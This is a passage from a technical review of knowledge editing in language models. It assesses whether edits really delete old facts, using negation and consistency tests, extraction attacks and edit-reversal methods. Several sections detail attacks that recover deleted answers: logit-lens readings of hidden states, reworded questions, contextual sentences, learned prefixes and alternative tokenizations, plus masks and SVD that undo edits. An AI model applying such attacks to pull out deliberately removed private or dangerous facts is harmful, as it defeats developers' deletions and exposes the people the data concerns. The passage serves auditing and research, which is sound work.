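Liu and colleagues' other test adds "not" to the prompt. If a model has been edited to give Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English, it contradicts the edit when it continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the new answer after MEMIT edits. In the last column, the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one to count.

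| Dataset | Ordinary question | Negated question | Negated question, looser measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| ZsRE (records no old answer to compare) | 95.5% | 87.0% | – |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 92.0% |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 80.3% |

Liu and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They edited the model with sentences such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked the ordinary question. In 81.5% of cases on MultiCounterFact, the model gave the answer that the edit had negated (in this example, "English"). They see both results as confirming their suspicion.

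They write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but WikiCounterFact is an exception. Llama gave the new answer to between 4.2% and 8.2% of WikiCounterFact's negated questions, depending on the method. However, by the looser measure, the new answer still beat the old one about 80% of the time. So the edit evidently affected the negated questions too, even though the model usually wrote something else.

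The bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models, which also handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered a question correctly without the "not", they repeated that answer 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did so 56.7% of the time on one set of factual questions and 86.5% on another. Even Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. The question sets and the version of Llama differ from those in the editing study, but that study's figure of 69.4% is well within the range for unedited models. Repetition was also more common when a model was confident in its original answer, and editing methods are designed to make the new answer highly probable.

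The way editing works suggests the same explanation. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is identical whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit acts at that token, so it can't depend on later words. Other parts of the model have to combine "English" with "not", as they would for any other fact.

Language models often handle negation badly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that unedited Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of ordinary prompts but only 50.5% of negated ones. Adding "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, but attention in later layers favoured the original answer again. When they disabled that attention, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

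In an earlier experiment comparing models before and after editing, Qin and colleagues changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Both edited models then completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the more an edit raised the probability of the new answer to the ordinary question, the more it raised it for the negated question, and the relationship was almost linear. So the edit does cause the wrong answer. But given how unedited models behave, an edited fact probably fails under negation in much the same way as an ordinary one. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to edit the negated statements themselves, which changed the models' behaviour but didn't fix their trouble with negation.

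Negation is an awkward test of removal because a model can pass it by recalling the answer that the developer wanted to delete. For example, after the edit, "French" is an acceptable completion of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not".

### Consequences and chains of facts

Two groups began testing the consequences of edits in 2023. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, pointed out that changing one fact should change others, which they called ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question. Four check that the change spreads:

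- to facts that follow by a logical rule, since if A is B's sibling then B is A's;
- to other names for the same subject;
- to facts about the new answer, such as whether Darrieux's mother tongue is Germanic;
- to questions that reach the subject indirectly, such as one about the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de…*

The other two check that the edit preserves facts that should stay the same, such as the subject's profession, or their existing siblings when the edit adds a new one.

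Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had taken effect and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand, so a lack of prior knowledge can't explain the failures. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Accuracy was much lower on logical consequences, especially for well-known subjects. For example, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more connected facts.

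They also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models by the answer the model gave. Only 20.5% to 27% of these replies gave the original answer. In the rest, the model either avoided answering, with words like "unknown", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Consequence tests therefore usually fail because the edit disrupted the model's answers, rather than because the old fact came back.

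*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that require combining two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly before editing. After editing, with the new answers counted as correct, it answered 7.4% correctly with ROME and 7.0% with MEMIT, although it could recall 88.3% and 96.2% of the individual edits, respectively. Prompting the model to reason in writing raised the score with ROME to 19.9%, probably because the model then has to state the edited fact before using it.

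Early MQuAKE scores may be unreliable for methods that apply or store many edits together. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in the 3,000-item subset most researchers used, the edits for some items made the official answers to 998 other items wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

Newer methods do much better on chains. Li and colleagues noticed that unedited models accept a new fact far more readily if a story explains it, for instance that a diplomatic agreement led to the Eiffel Tower being dismantled and moved to Rome. With such a story in the prompt, Qwen contradicted the new fact 6.6% of the time, down from 95.6%. Their method, CODE, gets the same effect without the story in the prompt. It first finetunes the model on reasoning that the original model wrote when given the story. It then trains the finetuned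 model, without the story, to match the predictions the original model makes with the story. Accuracy on chains reached as high as 83.5%, and the rate of self-contradiction fell as low as 1.8%.

So changing the weights can produce a consistent update, at least on models of seven or eight billion parameters. But such an update is, if anything, further from removal. A story about moving the tower to Rome makes sense only if the tower once stood in Paris, so training on it favours keeping the old fact.

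### What a perfect score would leave open

Some of the best results on these tests come from methods that don't change the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a separate list, splits a question into steps and has the model check each provisional answer against the list. With GPT-3.5, it correctly answered 91.1% of chained questions about real changes in the world when the list held the edits for one question at a time. Like IKE, both methods leave every fact stored in the weights in place.

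An edit to the weights could also pass these tests while the old answer remains in the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that passing wouldn't prove that an edit rests on meaning. It would show even less about whether the old answer was deleted, because none of the six tests searches for it, for example with prompts built to bring it back. The tests also don't check whether the model uses the new fact in a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several known quantities) or defends it in a debate.

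## Checking whether the old answer can still be extracted

A developer who has promised to delete a fact from a model, such as that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, has to check whether the edited model still contains it. Patil and colleagues treat this as a contest in which the developer edits the fact out and an attacker tries to extract it. A regulator, or the person the data is about, could run the same attacks to check the developer's work.

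### How many guesses the attacker gets

The attacker draws a small set of candidate answers from the edited model, and the deletion has failed if the old answer is among them. The number of candidates, B, is the attack budget. The score for a set of facts is a proportion:

AttackSuccess@B = (facts whose old answer is among the B candidates) / (facts tested)

Earlier studies of extraction gave the attacker one guess. Patil and colleagues offer three reasons for allowing more. Someone breaking into an account can often try several passwords. Someone harassing a person by email can write to every candidate address without knowing which is right. And people who have asked a company to delete their work address would probably not be satisfied if a simple procedure reliably produced a list of twenty candidates that included it.

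Random sampling provides another reason. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the old answer has probability p of appearing in each of k independent replies, then

P(it appears at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer that turns up in only 5% of replies has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in twenty replies. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations of unlearning can't detect this because they use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. It also explains that once a reply happens to contain the first token of a sensitive answer, the model assigns a much higher probability to the rest.

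An attacker with a bigger budget is also more likely to succeed by luck. A list of twenty widely spoken languages would include French, so an attacker could "extract" Darrieux's mother tongue from a model whose training data never mentioned Darrieux. This problem affects most of the results below.

### Reading hidden states as words

Two of the attacks that Patil and colleagues designed use the logit lens, a technique for turning a model's hidden states into words. To make a prediction, a model multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

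P(token | h) = softmax(W_U h)

Ordinary training doesn't require these early readings to make sense, but they tend to get closer to the final prediction from one layer to the next. In an edited model, the attacker can look for an answer that is prominent in the middle layers and then disappears in later ones.

The simpler of the two attacks collects the most probable tokens at several layers. On GPT-J it worked best with four tokens from each of five layers, or twenty candidates in total. The other attack collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, because if a deleted answer appears in the middle layers, its probability must rise and later fall. Both attacks require access to the model's weights.

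A third attack needs only the ability to send the model questions and read its answers. A separate model rewords the original question, and the attacker samples several answers to each version. With four rewordings and five samples each, the attacker again gets twenty answers.

Patil and colleagues tested the attacks on 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and that had one-token answers. They edited each fact separately with ROME, using the "dummy" edits described earlier. With twenty candidate answers per fact, rewordings recovered 29% of the old answers, and attacks on the hidden states recovered up to 38%. With only one candidate, attacks on the hidden states recovered 18%. When they used MEMIT for the same kind of edit on facts from ZsRE, recovery from hidden states reached 89%.

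The 18% is in some ways the most worrying of these numbers, because one guess is much less likely to succeed by luck than twenty. But some CounterFact questions have an obvious best guess, and the results don't include a guessing baseline, such as the success rate against a model that never learned the facts.

### Objectives designed for deletion

ROME and MEMIT can optimise for things other than a new answer, and Patil and colleagues compared six objectives. The table gives the results for ROME on GPT-J with twenty candidates. The hidden-state figures come from whichever of the two attacks did better.

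| What the edit tries to do | Recovered from hidden states | Recovered from rewordings | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer, as in an ordinary edit | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Make the model answer "dummy" | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Make the old answer improbable | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Make it improbable for several rewordings too | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 points |
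| Keep it out of the top tokens at many layers | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Spread probability evenly over all tokens at many layers | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

On CounterFact, an ordinary replacement edit left the old answer among the twenty candidates almost every time. Guessing may account for some of this. When a model is about to answer "English", its most likely tokens in the middle layers probably include other languages, and "French" is an obvious one. Languages are less likely to appear there when the model is about to answer "dummy". The same objective gave a recovery rate of 45% on ZsRE, so the near-certain recovery is specific to CounterFact.

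The last row of the table is the maximum-entropy objective. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and the edit pushes the logit-lens readings at many layers towards this state. With this edit, recovery from hidden states fell from 38% to 2.4%, but recovery from rewordings stayed at about 28%, almost the same as for "dummy". The edit had therefore hidden the answer from one kind of search without removing it.

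The success against hidden-state attacks also did not hold across all editing methods and models. With MEMIT in place of ROME, the maximum-entropy objective still left 39% of the answers recoverable from GPT-J's hidden states. On GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the attack that reads the top tokens recovered 6%, but the attack that tracks changes between layers recovered 41%. On Llama 2 7B, both hidden-state attacks recovered less than 5%, but rewording the question recovered 53%.

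Adding rewordings to the objective blocked the rewording attack only when the attacker used exactly the same rewordings as the developer. More forceful edits reduced the attack's success but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points. A developer could accept that loss for one dangerous fact, though probably not for thousands of routine deletion requests.

### Putting the old answer in the context

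Users rarely ask a question in isolation, and the text before it can bring the old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one after a suitable piece of text. They tried three kinds of text:

- a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, which for Darrieux would be a few sentences about the French language;
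- the old answer repeated several times;
- a question that contains the whole old fact, such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?"

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary, 68.2% after repetition and 34.5% after a question. The figures for ROME were 55.0%, 61.7% and 38.4%.

AlphaEdit's 72.5% failure rate covers only cases where at least one other method had already failed, so it doesn't show that seven in ten AlphaEdit edits revert when someone mentions the old answer. According to the appendix, Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing facts separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to produce edits. For each method, they added the texts and kept only the cases where the model reverted, then combined those cases. Without the number of discarded cases,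 nobody can convert the 72.5% into a rate for edits in general. The filtering makes more sense for the paper's other purpose, which was to find out what happens inside a model when it reverts.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a test without this filtering in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct with MEMIT and put one sentence before each question. If an edit changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, for instance, the sentence might mention that "he" started playing basketball in high school. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer appeared in the next 50 tokens and the old one didn't.

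| Sentence before the question | MEMIT edit successful | Unedited model passes the same test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.3% |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4% | 1.1% |
| Mentions the old answer | 46.4% | 0.4% |
| Mentions something related to the old answer | 72.7% | 0.9% |
| Mentions the new answer | 93.6% | 40.1% |

Mentioning the old answer cut the success rate by almost half. The model reverted less often than this suggests, because replies that gave the new answer and then mentioned the old one for any reason also counted as failures.

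The last column matters more for judging removal. An unedited model normally gives the new, false answer about 1% of the time, but it gave that answer 40.1% of the time after a sentence that only mentioned it. The model evidently copied the answer from the sentence, and it could copy an erased old answer in the same way. Like the tests with supporting passages that Gu and colleagues added, these tests show that edits are unreliable in conversation, but they are weak evidence about what the weights contain.

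Sentences that mention only something related to the old answer are more informative, because they don't supply the answer itself. For example, if an edit has changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a question about who develops the iPhone can be placed before the prompt about his employer. Park and colleagues compared such sentences with random ones, this time scoring only the first ten tokens. When the sentence was in the user's message, MEMIT edits succeeded 73.9% of the time after a related sentence and 87.4% after a random one. When it was not in a separate user message, the gap was smaller, 86.5% against 92.4%. Related text therefore disrupts edits more than random text does. But a related word also makes the old answer easier to guess, since a model with no information about Cook might still connect an iPhone with Apple.

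How often an edit survives such sentences depends heavily on the set-up. *SUIT* (2025) tested the same kinds of sentence and reported that 73.6% of MEMIT edits and 88.6% of AlphaEdit edits held after a mention of the old answer. In the filtered test by Xie and colleagues, however, AlphaEdit edits reverted more often than MEMIT edits after a Wikipedia summary.

### One prefix for many facts

A fairer search for the old answer would use the same added input for every fact, so that the input couldn't contain any particular answer. Baser and colleagues do this in MEMENTO, the method behind the 80% recovery rate mentioned at the start, by placing the same sixteen learned vectors before each question. These vectors have the same form as those that represent the model's input tokens, but they needn't correspond to any words.

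Training adjusts only these vectors, using 1,000 edited facts. It rewards the prefix for making the old answers probable, and more probable than the new ones. It also pushes the edited model's predictions towards those of the original model and penalises changes to unrelated text. Baser and colleagues then test the prefix on 1,000 held-out facts.

They did this for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B Instruct, each edited with five methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Recovery on the held-out facts ranged from 72% to 86% and averaged 80.07%. A prefix trained against one editing method also worked against the others, with recovery between 74% and 83%, so its success didn't depend on a quirk of one method. Even a prefix of one vector recovered more than half of the facts in MEMIT-edited models.

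They also searched for sixteen-token prefixes of ordinary text that someone could type into a chat window. These recovered 49.0% on average. Finding such a prefix requires the model's weights, but using it doesn't.

Here, "recovered" means that the edited model's top prediction, with the prefix, matched the original model's top prediction, whether or not the original model was right. Baser and colleagues found that the unedited models answered such prompts correctly only 35.8% of the time on average. If the held-out facts were similar, many of the matches restored the model's earlier prediction without restoring a true fact.

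### Recall or guesswork?

The prefixes also improved unedited models, so they do more than cancel an edit. With a prefix trained on edited models, unedited models gave correct answers 55.1% of the time, up from 35.8%, as judged by another language model. Under a stricter rule that required the reply to begin with the exact reference answer, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the prefix works partly by getting the model to state an answer immediately instead of starting a rambling sentence.

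The edited models may still have contained the recovered answers. The prefix was the same for every question and was trained on other facts, so it couldn't have contained the held-out answers. A correct answer had to come from the model's stored information about the subject or from a good guess. A prefix that helps a model recall facts in general could still be a useful audit tool, but it can't show how much of the recovery came from undoing the edit.

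Guessing is the more serious problem. A prefix trained on 1,000 facts can steer the model towards common languages when the question is about a mother tongue, and towards a handful of words when it is about a footballer's position. It can also steer the model away from the new answer, which removes one wrong option. Clues such as a French-sounding name can then be enough for the model to guess the old answer.

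A rough correction shows how much a guessing baseline could matter. Let r be the recovery rate and g the rate at which guessing would succeed for facts the model doesn't hold. If every fact is either held and recovered or else guessed, then

share of facts held = (r − g) / (1 − g)

For the learned vectors, where r = 80%, the share would be 71% if guessing succeeded 30% of the time and 60% if it succeeded half the time. For the text prefix, where r = 49%, it would be 27% and roughly zero. These guessing rates are only illustrations, because Baser and colleagues don't give a baseline. The result for the learned vectors would hold even if the baseline were fairly high, but the result for the text prefix might not.

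To measure g, a researcher could run the same procedure on a model that never learned the facts, but training such a model is expensive. A cheaper option is to teach a model unguessable facts, such as random birth dates for fictional people, then edit them out and try to recover them. None of the extraction results in this section come from such facts.

### Splitting the question into different tokens

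*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, avoids one source of guesswork because the attacker trains nothing and sees no old answers. Instead, the attacker changes how the text is divided into tokens. Most text can be divided in many ways. A program normally divides a given string the same way every time, but someone running an open-weight model can feed it another division. For example, "Darrieux" might be entered as several short fragments instead of its usual tokens. The characters are identical, so the question contains no new hint, but the hidden states differ and the edit may not take effect.

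They tried thirty random divisions of each question on five models, with six datasets and six editing and unlearning methods. They used only questions that the models had originally answered correctly. On average, 38.6% of the alternative divisions produced the old answer. AlphaEdit performed best overall, but the old answer still appeared in roughly 20% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

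For Llama 3 on questions about real authors, 70.1% of the alternative divisions gave the old answer before a MEMIT edit, and 43.8% did afterwards. Even an unedited model often fails on unusual divisions, so 70.1% is a more sensible baseline than 100%. Against that baseline, the edit removed the old answer in a bit over a third of the cases where it could have.

Baser and colleagues then built an attack that selects promising divisions by comparing hidden states, discards replies containing the new answer and ranks the rest by frequency. The old answer ranked first for 60.9% of facts and in the top five for 74.5%, compared with 30.7% and 36.9% when divisions were chosen at random. The attack can still benefit from guesswork, particularly since it rules out the new answer. But it needs neither the original model nor any examples of old answers, so it is harder to argue that the attack produces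 the old answers because it was trained to.

The paper also tested whether such an attack could tell edited facts from unedited ones. The attack did this quite well, with an F1 score of 84.2% (a measure that combines the share of edited facts it found with the share of flagged facts that had actually been edited). This is a problem for a developer trying to hide something, because the edit itself can reveal which facts are worth looking for.

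As a defence, Baser and colleagues included the divisions that had got past an edit in later edits. Fewer divisions then got through, but the edits changed more of the neighbouring knowledge. Patil and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they used forceful edits to defend against rewordings.

### What a failed extraction proves

If an attack recovers none of 587 deleted facts, then by a standard statistical rule of thumb its true success rate on similar facts is probably below 3/587, or about 0.5%. That would be a strong result for one attack, with one budget, on one model, but it wouldn't limit how many facts a different attack could recover.

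In several cases, whether a defence seemed to work depended on the attack used to test it. The objective that kept the old answer out of the top tokens held recovery to 4.4% against the attack it was designed to stop, but the other hidden-state attack recovered 20.3% of old answers, and 57% on ZsRE. The maximum-entropy objective looked nearly perfect until the attacker reworded the question.

An attack can fail because it is weak, even when the model still holds the old answer. On GPT-2 XL, rewording the question recovered only about 6% of the answers that ROME had replaced with "dummy", while reading the hidden states recovered 34%. A developer who had tested only rewordings might have reported a successful deletion. One precaution is to try the attack first on a model that is known to hold the facts but has been trained not to state them. If the attack can't recover the facts there, its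 failure on the edited model is very little evidence that the edit removed them.

Every attack described here leaves the model's weights unchanged. Further training may bring back answers that no prompt or reading of hidden states could find.

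## Why the old answer survives inside an edited model

Old answers come back often enough after editing to suggest that some trace of them remains in the model, but extraction tests can't show where. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) try to explain why ROME can change a model's answer by altering a single layer, even though the model seems to have several ways of recalling the fact. They hypothesise that the edit leaves the old fact in place and adds a signal strong enough to override whatever the rest of the model contributes.

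Earlier research makes this plausible. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined how a model recalls facts in a small dataset and found several separate mechanisms. None is enough alone, but their contributions add up to the right answer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that an edited fact sits mostly in the layer the edit changed, while knowledge from ordinary training is probably spread over several layers.

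### Two routes to an answer

Suppose a model has two routes from the name "Darrieux" to a mother tongue. The MLP route passes through the layer an edit changes, and the attention route passes through later layers the edit leaves alone. Each route adds to the score of a candidate answer, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation after the edit | English (MLP route) | French (attention route) | Answer |
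|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 12 | 3 | English |
| Question after a context that cuts the MLP route to a fifth | 2.4 | 3 | French |

If these were the only two candidates, softmax would give "English" a probability of 99.99% on the plain question. After the context, it would give "French" about 65%, although the score for "French" did not change. If the edit had removed "French" from both routes, "English" would still have scored higher, at 2.4 to 0.

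A real model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens, so weakening an edit could also lead it to give a third answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a case in which finetuning wiped out an edit that had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and the model then answered "London". Either what remained of "Paris" was too weak to outrank "London", or the finetuning had damaged it.

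### One mask for many edits

If all edits work by adding a strong signal, they may depend on the same few weights. Holmov and colleagues looked for such weights by training a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix W'. They multiplied the two entry by entry:

masked matrix = W' ⊙ K

A one in the mask K keeps the corresponding weight, and a zero deletes it. Training changes only the mask. It favours masks that make the old answer more probable than the new one and keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model, and it penalises masks that delete more than about 10% of the weights.

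For ROME, they edited 3,000 CounterFact facts separately, producing 3,000 edited matrices, and trained one mask on all of them. They then tested the mask on edits to 1,700 other facts from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask for one of the edited layers, and tested it on another batch of 1,000.

| Method and model | Weights deleted from the layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed | Unseen edits where the top prediction matches the original model's |
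|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the old answer becomes more probable than the new one. Without the mask, at most 7.2% of edits were reversed.

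The unseen facts used for ROME had only 204 different old answers, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers. That can't fully explain the reversals, because the mask also reversed 77% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and 59% of those to Llama 3.2 in ten relations its training had never covered. Baser and colleagues later trained similar masks and applied them to unedited models, where they mostly lowered factual accuracy. On GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. The masks therefore don't work by improving recall in general, which was part of how the learned prefixes worked.

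Only 18% of the weights the mask deleted had been changed by a large amount by ROME, so the mask also doesn't simply remove the weights that ROME changed most. Deleting weights in order of how much the edit had changed them also worked, but reversing more than 90% of edits this way required deleting about 30% of the layer's weights.

Holmov and colleagues then kept the mask in place while ROME computed new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which is too strong because 38% of edits still succeeded. They also don't report results for a random mask of the same size, so some of the drop may come from damage to the layer that ROME was trying to edit.

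### What the later attention layers add

A model adds up the outputs of its components, so the logit lens can measure how much each MLP or attention layer adds to the score of a particular answer. Holmov and colleagues measured this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B.

In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited MLP layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers then added much more to the new answer than it normally adds to a true one. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, but attention contributions jumped in layers 19 to 21. The MLP layers after the edited one behaved roughly as they do for unedited facts. The mask removed the jump in attention contributions and left most of the later MLP contributions unchanged.

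Holmov and colleagues call the jump "overattention", meaning that attention layers add more to the answer's score, not that they attend more strongly to the subject's name. They argue that this makes edits work, while the later MLP layers go on encoding the old fact. But any successful edit at "Darrieux" would probably increase the attention layers' contributions, since later attention has to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. The jump alone is therefore no evidence that "French" survives. The steady MLP contributions are better evidence, although they are averages and the match is only rough.

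The figures for Llama 3.2 also look odd. After a ROME edit, the new answer had an average probability of only 0.02%, compared with 87% on GPT-2 XL. That is very low for a successful edit, so the measurement may have used the wrong token.

Xie and colleagues studied attention in edited models as they revert to the old answer. They ran each model on the plain question, then on the question with added text that made it revert, and copied single hidden states from the second run into the first. Copying a state from an early layer, at the last token of the subject's name, made the new answer less probable, but the old answer still ranked below it when they decoded the states at that token. Copying a state from a late layer, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to put the old answer ahead. So the added text seems to weaken the edit in the early layers, and the old answer seems to arrive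 in later layers by another route.

They traced the late arrival to particular attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. They switched off every head whose output, read through the logit lens, gave the old answer a probability above 10%. In Llama 3 8B Instruct edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability after the added text from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. Across three models edited with ROME or MEMIT, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points.

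To look inside these heads, Xie and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction, each u is an output direction, and each σ gives the size of its piece, with the largest first. Blocking the 10% of output directions that most promoted the old answer lowered its probability from 61.4% to 48.6% in the same ROME-edited Llama model.

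Xie and colleagues conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show that. A direction that makes a model output "French" would also exist in a model that had never been trained on text about Darrieux. In addition, the added text always contained the old answer, so a head that copies words from the prompt would behave the same way.

They repeated the analysis on models that had unlearned facts about 26 subjects, using an automatic search to find text that brought the answers back. Blocking the top 10% of directions cut the old answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. The text didn't have to name the answer, but it may still have given the answer away, because they ran a separate search for each question with the answer as the target.

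### Taking an edit back out of the weights

SVD also offers a way to remove an edit without knowing what it was. ROME adds a single rank-one piece to a matrix. This piece is usually large, so it should be among the largest in the decomposition. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed this idea as a defence against malicious edits. They deleted the largest pieces of the edited matrix and checked whether the model's next token matched the original model's.

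In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Up to 15 pieces were deleted from each model. With the number of deletions that worked best for each model, the next token matched the original for 94.5% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% of those to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% of those to Qwen2.5 7B.

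A repair can count as a success without recovering the original fact. The original Llama model continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model continued it with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because the first token, "for", matches.

Deleting whole pieces removes every edit in the matrix, including any that someone wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reverse only chosen edits. It attaches a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, to each entry of the u and v vectors in the largest pieces. Training adjusts the gates until the model treats the chosen facts as it would if those pieces were gone. A penalty limits changes to the layer's output at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name.

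They inserted 100 CounterFact facts into each model and reversed 50 of them. The table shows next-token matches.

| Method and model | Chosen facts match the original model, before reversal | Chosen facts match the original model, after reversal | Other edits still match the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 21% | 59% | 55% |
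| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 33% | 84% | 84% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 26% | 50% | 57% |

The gates were trained on rewordings of the edited questions, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the original wording. For ROME edits to Mistral 7B, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell from 7.2 to 1.4, where zero means identical predictions.

They infer that a moderate number of edits occupy largely separate parts of the matrix. This fits ROME better than it fits the methods that edit several layers. With those methods, reversing half the edits in Llama disturbed over 40% of the rest. A simpler approach, using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, also did well on CounterFact. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, it scored 85% on both the chosen facts and the others.

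### Does undoing an edit show that the fact was still there?

An edit is an addition to a matrix, so anyone who saved the change can subtract it to recover the original weights. In the two-by-two example, the edit changed the first column of W from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the old column can't be worked out from the edited matrix alone. Subtracting the saved change would bring back "French", but the information would have come from the saved copy. Baser and colleagues similarly object that reversal studies alter the weights, so they don't establish whether the edited model could still produce the old answer without further changes.

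How serious this is depends on what information a reversal method uses. Youssef and colleagues use only the edited model and delete pieces of a matrix, which can't restore a value that the edit destroyed. If the model then gives the correct old answer, other than by chance, the edited weights must have contained the information needed to produce it. Similar reasoning applies to the mask when it is tested on unseen facts, because its training used the original model's predictions only for other facts. By the strict definition of erasure, these edits have failed, since someone with only the edited weights can recover the old answer.

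That still doesn't prove the outshouting hypothesis. "French" might come from a second route that was active all along, or from parts of the edited matrix that the edit had left intact but overridden. ROME changes how a matrix responds along only one direction of its input, so most of the original matrix remains. If there is a second route, replacing the edited layer's weights more thoroughly won't be enough to remove the old answer.

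Evidence for a second route has to come from an edited model whose weights have not changed since the edit. The hidden-state readings by Patil and colleagues and the contributions measured by Holmov and colleagues both meet this condition. The attention-head evidence does too, but it has a separate problem because the prompts named the old answer.

Baser and colleagues avoid that problem with their learned prefix, which contains no answers to the held-out questions. In MEMIT-edited models, the prefix shrank the vector that the edit adds to the MLP outputs at the subject's name. The reduction was 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. The old answer then gained support in about the same late layers as in the unedited model. Two routes would produce this pattern, but the vector shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover. Weakening the edit is therefore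 not enough to bring back the old answer, and Baser and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the recovery.

One of Youssef and colleagues' results with AlphaEdit is also hard to explain as a return to the original weights. In Llama 3 8B, reversal worked best when they deleted the 2,162 largest of the 4,096 pieces in every edited matrix. This removed much of the original matrix along with the edit, but the next token still matched the original model's 64% of the time. Other layers probably held much of what the model needed, though some of these matches will be common words rather than facts.

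### Do the results carry over to other editing methods?

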